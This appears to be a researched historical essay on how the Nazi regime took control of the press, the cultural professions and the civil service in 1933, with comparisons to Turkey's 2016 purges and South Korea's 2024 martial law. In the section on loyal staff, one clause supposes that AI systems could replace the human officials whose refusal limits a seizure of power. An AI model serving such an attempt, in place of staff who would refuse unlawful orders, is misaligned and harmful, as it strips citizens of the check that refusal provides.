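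Austria's socialists did fight in February 1934, but they lost. They were better armed than the German socialists, had no strong Communist rival and had watched the Nazis govern for a year, yet their leaders had expected defeat. Schönhoven still thinks a "heroic signal" would have been better than the German leaders' passive legalism. Grebing accepts that an honourable defeat would have allowed a more confident new start after Hitler, but she fears that a hopeless uprising would have given the Nazis an excuse for their terror and created a new legend of betrayal.

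The Nazis did not need that excuse, since they arrested and killed trade unionists anyway. But many more people would probably have died in a failed uprising, and Leipart could not know how much violence his caution would prevent. His chances also got worse the longer he waited. On 28 February Bavaria, Baden and several other states still had governments that might have refused to use their police against strikers, but by 2 May no state did. Even in February, however, Göring controlled the police in Berlin and the Ruhr, where a general strike would have had to succeed.

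## How the press and the cultural professions were brought under control

The press had no centre comparable to the headquarters, district offices and bank that allowed Ley to take over the free unions in a morning. In early 1933 Germany had more than 4,700 daily and weekly newspapers, more than any other industrialised country, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Writing the News*. Of these, 81 per cent were locally owned. Total circulation was 25 million, an average of little more than 5,000 copies a title. Eight big-city papers had an international reputation, but small-town papers dominated the market. The Nazis controlled less than 3 per cent of all titles.

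An order to confiscate every paper would have taken papers from Hugenberg, Hitler's coalition partner, and from thousands of small businesses whose owners did not oppose the government. The Nazis also lacked the people to staff so many newsrooms. Even the vacancies that opened in 1933 went partly to untrained party loyalists, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Press in the Third Reich*.

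Radio was much easier to take over. Papen's government had ended private shareholding in the broadcasting companies in 1932, so Hitler's ministers inherited a state system and only had to change the people who ran it. They later subsidised a cheap set, the "People's Radio", and Germans had bought about 1.5 million by 1935.

### Bans and seizures

The government started by temporarily banning newspapers under the emergency decree of 4 February. A banned paper lost sales and advertising but still had to pay wages and rent, so even a short ban gave the publisher a reason to avoid a second one.

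After the Reichstag fire, the Communist and Social Democratic papers disappeared. SA and SS men broke into the two parties' offices and smashed the presses. The *Münchener Post*, a Social Democratic paper that had published exposés of Hitler for a decade, closed on 9 March, the day the Nazis took over Munich. The state seized the parties' printing plants and often handed them to the Nazi Party.

Bans were less useful against the papers that remained, because they punished an article only after people had read it, and a banned newspaper could not print the government's view. On 15 March Joseph Goebbels told journalists that he did not want "a state of continual bans".

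### The Propaganda Ministry and its instructions

Goebbels had become a minister two days earlier. The decree that created his Ministry for Popular Enlightenment and Propaganda left Hitler to define its tasks and let him move work from other ministries, even if this changed those ministries' basic responsibilities. *Anfänge und Ideologie der Reichskulturkammer* (Dahm, 1986) describes how Goebbels used this provision to take the whole cultural department from Frick's interior ministry. On 30 June the *Ordinance About the Competencies of the Ministry for National Information and Propaganda* (1933) made him responsible for all "intellectual influence on the Nation".

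The ministry dealt with newspapers mainly through a daily press conference in Berlin. At the first one, Goebbels told journalists that they would receive instructions as well as information (SwissEduc's *Nazi Propaganda* reproduces his remarks in translation). They would learn what had happened, what the government thought about it and how best to convey that to the public. Party propaganda offices passed the instructions on to regional and local papers.

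Many of the instructions were narrow. In July 1933 the ministry reminded editors never to announce Hitler's travel plans, even if a local Nazi office had released them. In April 1935 it asked them to stop printing photographs of ministers at dinner behind rows of bottles. After the pogrom of November 1938 it allowed papers to report broken windows and burning synagogues, but it barred these reports from the front page and, for the time being, banned pictures.

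Country Studies' *The Consolidation of Power* argues that the regime did not need elaborate press censorship, because the remaining editors soon worked out what was acceptable. The ministry did issue detailed instructions, even about bottles, but these told editors what to do with a story, and the editors still read and cut the articles themselves.

Small papers depended on news agencies because a paper with 5,000 buyers could not afford correspondents in Berlin or abroad. In December 1933 the government merged the two main agencies, Wolff's Telegraph Bureau and Hugenberg's Telegraph Union, into a single German News Office under state control. After that, a local editor who printed agency copy unchanged was printing what the government had approved, which saved him work and reduced his risk.

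### Pressure on owners

Ullstein, a Jewish family firm in Berlin, was the largest publishing company in Europe, with 10,000 employees. Officials forced the family off the board in 1933 and made them sell the company in 1934. The Mosse family, who published the liberal *Berliner Tageblatt* and ran a worldwide advertising agency, fled abroad and lost control of their papers.

The Nazi Party's publishing house, Franz Eher, was the main buyer of newspapers. It often bought through holding companies that hid its identity, and paid less than the market price. Its director, Max Amann, was also president of the Reich Press Chamber, which decided who could be a publisher. He could therefore put a competitor out of business and then acquire its newspaper.

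In April 1935 Amann used this position to change the rules on newspaper ownership. According to *All One Voice*, a newspaper report from Berlin, his decree made publishers register everyone with a share in a paper and prove "Aryan" descent back to 1800. It also barred joint-stock companies, cooperatives and professional organisations from publishing newspapers, which threatened the Catholic press in particular. The Nazi Party's nominees were exempt.

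### The Reich Chamber of Culture

The licensing of artists and writers grew out of a dispute between Nazis. In the summer of 1933, Ley wanted to absorb the musicians', actors' and artists' associations into his Labour Front. On 13 July, Goebbels complained to Hitler's chancellery that Ley still thought in Marxist terms, and said he would propose a chamber of culture based on the same associations. Dahm finds no sign of the idea in the ministry's earlier plans. The nearest model was a provisional chamber for the film industry, which the cabinet set up on 14 July.

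At a meeting on 31 August, Goebbels's state secretary, Walther Funk, presented the draft law as a way to stop "revolutionary" disorder in the arts. The interior, labour and economics ministries objected that it could unsettle business, but the cabinet passed it with minor changes on 22 September.

The law let Goebbels organise everyone whose occupation fell within his ministry's field into public corporations. There were seven chambers, for literature, the press, radio, theatre, music, the visual arts and film. The requirement to join was easy to miss, because the law brought it in only by applying the rules of the film chamber to the others. An order of 1 November spelled it out in two sections:

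- Under section 4, anyone who helped to produce, reproduce, distribute, preserve or sell cultural goods had to belong to the appropriate chamber. Employees, foreigners and non-profit bodies all had to comply.
- Under section 10, a chamber could reject or expel a person if facts showed that he lacked the "reliability and suitability" for his work.

Section 10 of the order took most of its wording from the ordinary German trade code, which let the authorities refuse a licence to an unreliable theatre manager. The trade code specified the grounds for refusal, but the order left them to the chamber presidents. Karl-Friedrich Schrieber, the chamber's legal adviser, held that the presidents were not even allowed to set general rules. In the summer of 1935 Goebbels still thought it too early to define grounds for expulsion.

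This vagueness let the ministry change its policy without changing the law. At first the chambers admitted Jews without restriction, except for newspaper editors. In February 1934 Goebbels said that Jews were generally unsuited to look after Germany's cultural goods, and that spring the chambers began to restrict Jewish admissions. From 1935 they used section 10 to expel their Jewish members, although the economics minister fought the policy bitterly.

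Enrolment took only about five weeks. The chambers accepted existing professional associations whole, so each association's members automatically became chamber members. A bookseller already in the trade directory did not have to do anything. By 21 December 1933 the chambers had taken in 63 associations, with a central office of five people, including a typist. Nobody had yet screened the members individually, but the chambers could decide later whom to remove.

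Members also funded the chambers through their dues, because Goebbels had promised the finance ministry that the state would pay nothing. An address-book publisher in Düsseldorf complained that his association wanted 2 per cent of his turnover, which came to 1,000 marks a year for a business with two employees. A stationer in Saxony was paying dues to five associations for the paper trade alone.

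Many people in the arts had reasons to welcome the chambers. Steinweis (1991), in *Weimar Culture and the Rise of National Socialism*, estimates very roughly that a third of artists were unemployed in 1932. A body that kept amateurs out and regulated contracts offered them some protection. In a February 1934 speech, the composer Richard Strauss, president of the music chamber, called the Chamber of Culture the decades-long dream of German musicians (quoted in World ORT's *Reichskulturkammer and Reichsmusikkammer*). The literature chamber set minimum charges for lending libraries and issued a standard contract between authors and publishers. Dahm warns against treating such measures as mere camouflage.

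### The Editors' Law

The cabinet passed a separate, stricter law for journalists on 4 October 1933. It covered everyone who shaped the content of a newspaper or political periodical through text, news or pictures, including news agency staff. Section 1 of the *Law on Editors* (1933) made this work a public function regulated by the state. Only people on a professional register could do it.

Applicants had to be German citizens, at least 21 years old and professionally trained. They also had to be of "Aryan" descent and could not be married to someone who was not. Having one Jewish grandparent, or a spouse with one, was enough to disqualify an applicant, though Goebbels could make exceptions to the racial rule. Another clause required applicants to have the qualities needed to influence the public, which allowed officials to turn away political opponents without having to name any party or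 opinion.

The law took away publishers' right to decide the content and policy of their newspapers, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in *Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany Target the Press* (2017). Section 30 allowed a publisher to dismiss an editor for his views only if they breached the editor's public duties or the paper's agreed guidelines. A publisher who disliked the government could therefore do little to remove an editor who followed its instructions.

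Journalists who stayed on the register gained job security. The Arolsen Archives' *Nazi Germany’s Schriftleitergesetz* compares their new status to that of civil servants, whom an employer could hardly dismiss if they behaved as the state wished. It gives this security as one reason the law met little opposition.

Section 14 of the Editors' Law required editors to keep out of the paper anything that might weaken Germany's strength, defence, culture or economy, or "the community will of the German people". Special press courts dealt with violations, and Goebbels appointed all their judges. He could also strike an editor off the register himself if the courts were too slow. Anyone who worked as an editor without being registered risked a fine or up to a year in prison.

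The law also ended the newspapers' practice of employing a "responsible editor", often a person of no importance, to go to jail for his colleagues' mistakes. Now the writer of an article, the editor who accepted it and the editor-in-chief all had to answer for it. According to Time's *Foreign News*, Goebbels told 300 Berlin journalists that the government might sometimes be mistaken, but that nothing better could replace it, so editorial scepticism only made people uneasy.

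### Why licensing needed fewer censors

The Editors' Law, which took effect in January 1934, let the ministry rely on editors to censor their own newspapers. Editors already checked every page before it went to press, and now they could lose their profession for letting the wrong article through. To approve every page itself, the ministry would have needed censors on duty in hundreds of towns, most of them late at night.

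The vague wording of section 14 made this more effective. With a censor's written list, editors would have known what they could safely print. Without one, a cautious editor had to guess. Cutting too much made the paper duller, but an editor who cut too little could lose his livelihood, and officials could send him to a concentration camp if they thought he had meant to harm Germany. The law also instructed editors to monitor how their colleagues performed their duties.

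The ministry could then concentrate on a few prominent papers and on complaints. Its officials wrote in their published justification for the Chamber of Culture law that statutes, courts and police would become less important as means of compulsion than institutions that organised people by profession. Dahm describes this as a change from policing people to controlling them through their legal status.

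Licensing required a bureaucracy. The Chamber of Culture had about 2,050 employees by the end of 1937, and they spent much of their time on dues, exemptions and disputes over who belonged where. Enforcement was uneven. In 1941 the literature chamber was still threatening to penalize two municipal library directors, in Halle and Liegnitz, because they had never joined. These gaps had little political effect, since unregistered librarians were still forbidden to lend banned books.

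### Closures, dismissals and surviving papers

A German newspaper researcher calculated in 1934 that 1,031 papers had closed since Hitler took office and 3,097 remained, according to JTA's *More Than 1,000 Papers Suppressed by Nazi Rule* (1934). His figures imply that there were about 4,100 papers at the start and that a quarter of them had closed. The museum's starting figure is 4,700, probably because the two counts define a newspaper differently. The number of journalists who lost their jobs is less certain. The Arolsen Archives put it at "many hundreds" when the Editors' Law took effect, which excludes those whose papers had already closed or who had already fled.

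By 1944, political closures and wartime shortages had left no more than 1,100 newspapers. About half still had private or institutional owners, but these papers sold only about 4.4 million copies, compared with 21 million for the Nazi Party's papers. The private owners had to follow the same instructions as the party's papers.

The *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal daily with many readers abroad, is the best-known survivor. Goebbels found it useful for showing foreigners that such a paper could still appear. It kept a more sober tone than the party press, but it could not campaign against the government or choose its staff freely. In October 1933 it printed a pledge of loyalty to Hitler by 88 writers. Its Jewish owners gave up their shares in 1934, and the paper continued until Hitler had it closed in August 1943.

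After the war, several journalists claimed that they had written "between the lines", and many readers remembered looking for such hints. *Audiences of Nazism* finds some of these claims unconvincing but accepts that the media of the time did contain ambiguity. Even a successful hint reached only readers who already suspected something, and it gave them nothing they could quote in public. A newspaper that relied on hints could preserve private doubts but could no longer expose what the government was doing.

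The Jewish communities' papers were freer in one respect, since they did not have to print the ministry's talking points. But the authorities forbade non-Jews to buy or read them, and after the pogrom of November 1938 they closed the papers that remained.

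## The civil service purge and the records that guided it

Goebbels controlled journalists by deciding who could stay on a professional register. Civil servants were harder to remove because the constitution protected all but the holders of a few "political" posts. In early 1933 a minister could not legally remove a judge, schoolteacher or tax inspector for their opinions.

Local Nazis began driving town officials out of their offices in February and March, before any law allowed it, often because party members wanted the jobs. Nobody could lawfully dismiss these officials, so many of them applied for their pensions, which towns already short of money then had to pay. Frick, the interior minister, also wanted to remove opponents, but he wanted to stop the party's regional leaders from running their own purges. On 24 March, the day after the Enabling Act passed, he told the cabinet that it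 urgently needed to reform civil service law. The cabinet issued the law two weeks later.

### The law of 7 April 1933

Section 1 of the *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933), as translated in German History in Documents and Images, allowed dismissals "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law". The law covered about 1.5 million officials of the Reich, the states, the towns and public corporations, including judges, teachers, professors and policemen. The government also applied it to public employees and workers without civil service status, who were at least as numerous.

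| Section | Whom it affected | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Officials who joined after 9 November 1918 without the usual training or "other qualifications" | Dismissal, three months' pay, no pension |
| 3 | Officials of "non-Aryan descent" | Retirement |
| 4 | Officials whose political past cast doubt on their support for the "national state" | Dismissal, three months' pay, then three quarters of the pension |
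| 5 | Any official | Transfer, even to a lower post, on the old salary |
| 6 | Any official, "to simplify administration" | Retirement, with the post left empty |

Section 8 denied pensions to people removed under sections 3 and 4 if they had served less than ten years, so "retirement" meant dismissal for many officials whom the republic had appointed.

Section 2 targeted the "party-book officials" whom the republic had supposedly appointed for their party loyalty. A regulation of 11 April declared all Communists unsuitable under this section, but the section did not fit those who had joined the service before the revolution of November 1918. In July the cabinet added section 2a, which covered all Communists.

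Section 3 was the first major Nazi law to target Jews for being Jewish, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*. President Hindenburg insisted on exempting officials who had been in service by August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. The interior ministry accepted this easily, probably because its officials believed that most Jews had avoided military service, which the personnel files showed to be wrong. The exemptions lapsed in 1935, the year after Hindenburg died.

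Section 4 was the most important politically because it could apply to almost anyone. It said officials "can" be dismissed, so superiors could spare those they needed. Frick told his colleagues on 25 April that a dismissal needed no specific reason. He added that membership of the Centre Party gave no protection, although the party had obtained a promise to the contrary before voting for the Enabling Act.

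Under section 7, the highest Reich or state authority decided each case, and the official could not appeal. A regulation of 6 May gave him three days to comment, "where feasible". The authorities had to notify everyone affected by 30 September 1933. Frick wanted a short purge followed by a return to normal civil service law because he feared a long one would damage the administration. Göring thought six months too short for Prussia and pointed out that Mussolini's comparable law of 1925 had run for two years.

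*The Politics of Administration* (1977) notes that the authorities opened cases very quickly but processed them slowly. The government extended the deadline several times, and some cases stayed open until a new civil service law replaced the purge law in 1937. The top authorities could not delegate decisions, so each file had to pass through every level of the hierarchy. The personnel offices were themselves full of newcomers. Some officials also delayed cases on purpose, hoping that time would run out, but these delays are hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness.

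### How many officials lost their posts

Nobody made a full count of the removals at the time. Schütze, who headed the interior ministry's personnel department, published the best-known figures in a 1937 book about Frick and his ministry. They cover only the general and internal administration. The table adds Hamburg's own figures and the museum's figures for the Prussian justice system, and shows only removals on racial or political grounds.

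| Group | Size | Removed under sections 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials, Prussia | 1,663 posts | 12.5% |
| Senior officials, other states | 2,339 posts | 4.5% |
| Middle and lower officials, Prussia | Not given | 1.1% |
| Middle and lower officials, other states | Not given | 1.8% |
| Judges, prosecutors and justice officials, Prussia | 6,560 people | 3.5% |
| All grades, Hamburg | 2,666 posts | Just under 4% |

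Prussia lost more senior officials than other states, mainly because Social Democrats and Jews had risen to senior posts there more often. Frick's ministry also had little influence over personnel decisions in the other states.

Sections 5 and 6 affected another 15.5 per cent of senior officials in Prussia and about 5 per cent in the other states. Some of these cases were political, because a sympathetic superior could use section 6 to spare a colleague the disgrace and the pension cut that came with section 4. Others were unrelated to the Nazis' aims. *The Politics of Administration* points out that the government used section 6 to pension off many officials whom it had suspended in the budget cuts of 1923.

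Departments also differed widely. By December 1933 the Reich finance administration had opened 253 cases under section 4. It removed 49 people. It dropped 172 cases because it did not regard membership of the Social Democrats or the Centre as sufficient grounds. The labour exchanges and unemployment insurance offices, where many Social Democrats worked, removed 3,160 employees and workers, 2,092 of them under section 4.

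These figures probably understate the purge. Schütze counted posts, some of which may have been vacant, and his totals omit both town halls, where the party made its deepest inroads, and the people whom local Nazis had driven out before 7 April. Even so, in most of the administrations with figures, sections 2 to 4 removed fewer than one official in twenty. From late 1935 the navy and several ministries wanted to rehire people who had lost their posts. The office of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the party, blocked this in 1936, but many of them probably returned because of wartime staff shortages.

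### The effect on those who stayed

The purge frightened many more people than it removed. Hanns Seel, who drafted the law, said in April that the ministry did not intend to reopen hundreds of thousands of cases. But a personnel officer could not know whom the law affected without asking, so he usually sent the questionnaire to nearly all his staff. Some officials evidently still did not know six months after the law whether they would keep their jobs, because in October 1933 the interior ministry told other departments to let employees know, if they asked, whether a case against them was pending.

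Former supporters of the republican parties had to show that they had changed their minds, for example by working for the Nazi Party or its welfare organisation. Superiors reported on their progress, sometimes regretting that a man had not managed to "live himself into" National Socialist ideas. The finance ministry tried to keep capable people, and when local party offices demanded a dismissal, it often transferred the official to another town instead. It could not protect those who kept criticising the Nazis openly.

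The remaining officials cooperated partly out of fear, but many also thought that Jews and Communists should never have held office. The purge did not create a Nazi civil service. The ministries kept most of their experienced staff, and party officials complained about this for years. Hitler still distrusted the civil service in November 1934. But an official who considered objecting to an order now knew that his superiors could dismiss him without giving a reason and that no court would hear his case.

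### What the personnel offices had to find out

To apply the law, a personnel office needed to know when an official had joined and with what training, who his grandparents were, and what he had done in politics. Its own files covered his training and career. They might include his religion, but the office had no reason to record his grandparents' religion.

The regulation of 11 April solved this problem by making officials prove their own descent. *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans* (1933), in the Jewish Virtual Library's text, defined anyone with one non-Aryan grandparent as non-Aryan, and the authorities were to assume this if a grandparent had belonged to the Jewish religion. Anyone who had not been in service by August 1914 had to produce birth certificates, his parents' marriage certificate or military papers. Civil registration had covered the whole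 of Germany only since 1876, so evidence about grandparents was usually in church registers. Officials who wanted to keep their jobs went to the parish office for the certificates, so the state did not have to search these registers itself.

Achim Gercke, an expert on "racial research" at the interior ministry, ruled on doubtful cases. The ministry thought it unnecessary to demand full proof from everyone, but Gercke insisted on it and complained bitterly when he met resistance. The extra paperwork was enormous, and few of the people who had to provide it were Jewish.

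According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the Prussian finance minister ordered the immediate dismissal of employees who had denied their Jewish descent or given false information about their party membership on the questionnaires. Officials had found them by checking the answers, but they did not have to check every form thoroughly, since the threat of dismissal gave people a reason to answer truthfully.

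The Nazis could check an official's political past in files that the republic had created to defend itself. In 1930 Prussia had forbidden its civil servants to belong to the Nazi or the Communist Party, and its political police had kept watch on both. On the night of the Reichstag fire, the Berlin police used existing lists to arrest Communists. The Gestapo, which Göring founded in April 1933, inherited the political police's card indexes. The seizure of party and union offices that spring also gave the authorities any membership lists that local branches had not managed to destroy. Many Social Democrats were easy to identify without such lists because they had served as councillors or spoken at public meetings.

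Colleagues supplied other information, such as private remarks and friendships. Denunciation was so common that it threatened the administration's work, and on 17 March Göring forbade Prussian officials to report their superiors. Hans von Helms, a personnel officer in the Prussian interior ministry, nevertheless denounced the ministry's state secretary, Ludwig Grauert, to the Nazi Party's highest court. The court found the evidence too weak. Grauert had offended party members by suggesting that the party should shrink to a small elite now that it was in power. Ambitious people could thus use denunciation against rivals within the regime as well as against its opponents.

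### Punched cards and the census of June 1933

Some writers have said that the regime identified its victims with a more modern technology, the punched card, which recorded facts about a person as holes in fixed positions. According to the catalogue of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, three machines processed the 1933 census. One punched the cards, another sorted them, and the third computed the totals. The machines came from Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary.

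Edwin Black argues in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that this equipment allowed the regime to target Jews by name, beginning with the census of 16 June 1933. Dehomag won a contract worth 1.35 million marks to process the returns for Prussia's 41 million people. In a hall in Berlin, about 450 staff copied the answers onto cards. In column 22, for religion, a hole in position 3 meant "Jew". The clerks also filled in a separate card for each Jewish person, recording the place of birth.

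Black's own account makes it very unlikely that these cards guided the civil service purge. The questionnaires reached the hall only in mid-September, about two weeks before the law's original deadline. At the planned rate of 450,000 cards a day, the staff could have punched fewer than seven million of the 41 million before the deadline. The cards also recorded religion rather than descent, so a Protestant official with a Jewish grandmother would have appeared only as a Protestant. Black's list of the details on each card includes occupation and place of residence, but no name. The paper forms identified households, so clerks could have copied names from them by hand, without Dehomag's machines.

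The census did produce detailed statistics. It showed, for example, that about 26,000 observant Jews lived in the Berlin district of Wilmersdorf, where they made up 13.5 per cent of the population. A government could use such figures to plan its policies, but not to identify which clerks to dismiss. Black nevertheless repeated in 2021 that the census had given Hitler the names and locations of Germany's Jews.

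The wider dispute concerns the use of census data and punched cards in later years. The 1939 census asked about descent as defined by the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, and the concentration camp administration began using punched cards in 1942. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* says that the camps used the cards to track prisoners and their skills, while the Nazis used paper records and local knowledge to find the people they deported and killed. An earlier article on the history of the technology, also titled *Locating the victims* (Kistermann, 1997), had argued against claims that the authorities used the censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 in the Holocaust.

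Historians who reviewed Black's book were more divided over Germany itself. Friedländer (2001), in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, accepts that the authorities used punched cards to identify Jews by ancestry in Germany and the territories it annexed, and thinks the resulting lists were probably the basis for deportations from these areas. He credits an earlier study by Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth (1984) with showing this. David Cesarani replied to Black in Times Higher Education that the machines only sped up the processing of data that people had collected, and did not identify anyone themselves.

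Friedländer objects mainly to Black's comparison of France with the Netherlands. Black argues that far fewer Jews died in France because the man in charge of the French punched-card system never handed over lists of Jews. Friedländer answers that the SS and the French police still deported almost all the foreign Jews they were looking for, while most French Jews escaped. If the missing lists had been decisive, the foreign Jews would have been as hard to find as the French ones. This is a strong argument against treating technology as the main cause, although it doesn't settle how much the machines helped inside Germany after 1939. There is no good evidence that they helped with the purge of 1933.

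### Turkey after July 2016

Turkey's purge in 2016 shows how much faster a government can act when it already has the names of the people it wants to remove. On the evening of 15 July, part of the army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The attempt had failed by morning, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States. His movement ran schools and had many members in the police and the courts.

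On 16 July the council that oversees judges' careers suspended about 2,700 judges and prosecutors, nearly a fifth of the total. It could not have investigated so many people overnight. Two days later Johannes Hahn, the European Union's enlargement commissioner, said it looked as if the lists had been prepared in advance. Erdoğan's government had been in open conflict with Gülen's movement since December 2013, when prosecutors opened corruption cases against people close to several ministers, so it had had more than two years to collect names. Lists prepared in advance therefore do not show that Erdoğan knew about the coup.

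Some dismissals hardly relied on records. The police also detained two judges of the Constitutional Court, Alparslan Altan and Erdal Tercan. In August the court's other judges dismissed them, relying on information from the two men's social circle and on opinions the other judges had formed over time.

On 20 July the government declared a state of emergency, which allowed the cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, to issue decrees with the force of law. A decree that month allowed the authorities to dismiss anyone they considered to have a link with a terrorist organisation. Later decrees dismissed people by listing them in an annex, and officials learned that they had lost their jobs by finding their names in the official gazette. A single decree on 1 September removed about 50,000 people. By the time the emergency ended in July 2018, the decrees had dismissed some 125,000 public employees, roughly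 4 per cent of the total. In December 2016 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, criticised the government for dismissing people by list without giving individual reasons.

The most important digital evidence came from ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that anyone could download from public app stores for part of its existence. Turkey's intelligence service obtained data from its server and matched internet connections to telephone subscribers to produce a list of about 100,000 supposed users, whom prosecutors treated as members of Gülen's organisation. In December 2017 the chief prosecutor in Ankara admitted that the list wrongly included 11,480 phone numbers. Other apps, including some for music and prayer times, had connected these phones to ByLock's server without their owners' knowledge. About one identification in ten was therefore wrong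 about whether the person had even used the app.

The number of mistaken dismissals is harder to estimate. At first, dismissed officials had no effective way to challenge the decrees. In January 2017 the government set up a commission to review them, and by January 2023 it had decided 127,292 applications and accepted 17,960, or 14 per cent. This is not a reliable error rate, because the government and the judicial council chose the commission's members, and the commission relied on loose evidence of a "link", such as an account at a bank connected with the movement. An independent court might have found many more mistakes.

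The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Turkey in several cases. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020) it found that the Turkish courts had not properly examined why a public employee had lost his job. In *Turan and Others v. Turkey* (2021) it held that the detention of 427 judges and prosecutors had been unlawful. *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) concerned a teacher convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because he had used ByLock. The European Court held that the Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime, without establishing what he knew or intended. A Turkish court retried him in 2024 and convicted him again.

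### What records speed up and what they do not

Turkey could match records faster largely because every citizen has an identity number, which appears in employment, telephone and bank records. Germany had no such number in 1933, so each official had to connect the records himself by bringing certificates from different registries to his personnel office. Demanding more records could even slow the purge, as Gercke's insistence on full proof did.

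But finding names took only part of the time. German personnel offices opened cases quickly, then waited for a minister or a state's highest authority to sign each one. Turkey avoided this delay by putting thousands of names into a single decree. That was a legal choice rather than a technical one, and Frick's ministry could have done the same with typed lists if it had been willing to give up deciding each case individually.

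Even with better records, officials in both governments still had to judge who was loyal. A baptismal register showed only a grandparent's religion, and a server log showed only that a phone had connected to an app. Officials interpreted such facts differently. The German finance ministry dropped most of its cases against members of republican parties, while Turkish courts imprisoned people for using ByLock. When a government dismissed people before examining the evidence, faster matching also spread mistakes faster. The Turkish council suspended 2,700 judges and prosecutors in a day, but the commission that reviewed the dismissals by decree took more than five years to finish.

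Finally, a list has no effect unless other people act on it. A suspended judge loses his power only if clerks stop bringing him cases and the police stop carrying out his orders. In March 1933, the SA needed hardly any records to remove officials from town halls, because it could occupy the buildings and the police did not stop it.

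## The need for loyal staff and how the Nazis met it

A government that wants to disable other institutions needs people to make the arrests, guard the prisoners and pay the guards. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume wrote that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards by their opinions. So a seizure of power can go only as far and as fast as the supply of loyal, competent staff allows, at least until AI systems can do the same work.

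But a ruler needs loyalists only where ordinary officials refuse to obey. If most clerks and policemen carry out any order that looks lawful, a few loyalists in the right posts may be enough. In the Kapp Putsch in Berlin in 1920 and the declaration of martial law in Seoul in 2024, enough ordinary staff held back for the attempts to fail.

### The Kapp Putsch of March 1920

On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade of about 5,000 men, which the government had ordered to disband, marched into Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, the army commander there, organized the march. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fight other soldiers, so the elected ministers fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart.

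Kapp now held the government buildings, but senior ministry officials refused his instructions, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. Within two days a general strike had stopped Berlin's trams and cut off gas, water and electricity in much of the city. About 12 million people joined the strike across the country. Kapp gave up on 17 March.

*A Cursed Inheritance* (Bondeli 2025), a study of police leadership in Prussia, credits the strike with defeating the putsch. The strike was probably a stronger pressure than the officials' refusal, but the refusal came before the strike took hold, and Kapp could not have paid his soldiers for long without the central bank. Officials outside Berlin were less firm. Some in the Prussian administration supported Kapp, and the Prussian government later removed several of them.

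The putsch is therefore poor evidence that German officials were devoted to the republic. Kapp had no legal appointment, and the elected government was still issuing orders from Stuttgart, so a cautious official could refuse him by following the rules. In 1933 the same caution favoured Hitler, whom the president had appointed. Strikers were also in a stronger position in 1920, when few union members were out of work.

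### South Korea's martial law of 3 December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's conservative president, faced a parliament controlled by the opposition. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can require the president to lift martial law, so he had to keep the number voting to lift it below 151.

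Yoon had tried to secure loyal staff in advance. According to an analysis by the German research institute GIGA (2025), he had given key posts in the army, police, intelligence service and prosecutor's office to former pupils of his high school. Commanders of the units involved had met secretly during 2024.

This loyalty did not extend far down the ranks. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes what individual officers did that night. At 22:46 Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the airspace over Seoul, refused to let the special forces' helicopters through because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. He refused twice more, and the helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island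 where the Assembly stands. Legal officers raised formal objections, and one army corps stayed in barracks after its legal director advised that the order was unlawful.

Vague orders made it easier to stall. The Diplomat (2025) quotes a retired general who said field commanders had received only broad directives, so an officer could ask for clarification without openly disobeying. The Korea Times (2024) reports that at the National Election Commission, whose servers Yoon wanted searched, some soldiers passed the time eating instant noodles at a nearby shop. One major had questioned the mission, and his superior allegedly beat him and forced him onto the bus.

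Meanwhile lawmakers climbed over the walls, and civilians blocked the soldiers' way. Yoon told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Kwak told his men not to. At 01:02 the 190 lawmakers present voted unanimously to end martial law, and about three hours later Yoon accepted the result.

If the helicopters had arrived at about 23:00, the soldiers would have met far fewer lawmakers and civilians. The Constitutional Court's verdict, translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (Moon, 2025), attributes the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". "Passive" is accurate, but the police did blockade the Assembly, and other troops took over the election commission's offices, confiscated phones and filmed the computer systems. According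 to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

The case of Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, shows how hard it can be to distinguish refusal from compliance. Won counts him among those who resisted, because he did not carry out the order to arrest lawmakers. But he had sent the police to the Assembly, and prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. At his appeal he said he deeply regretted not actively opposing the orders.

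The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection, finding that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 (Yoon Min-sik, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made*, 2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in the first of his martial law cases to reach it (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December an appeal court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, in a case about drone flights over North Korea that Yoon had ordered to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts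 ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

### Auxiliary police, new members and commissioners

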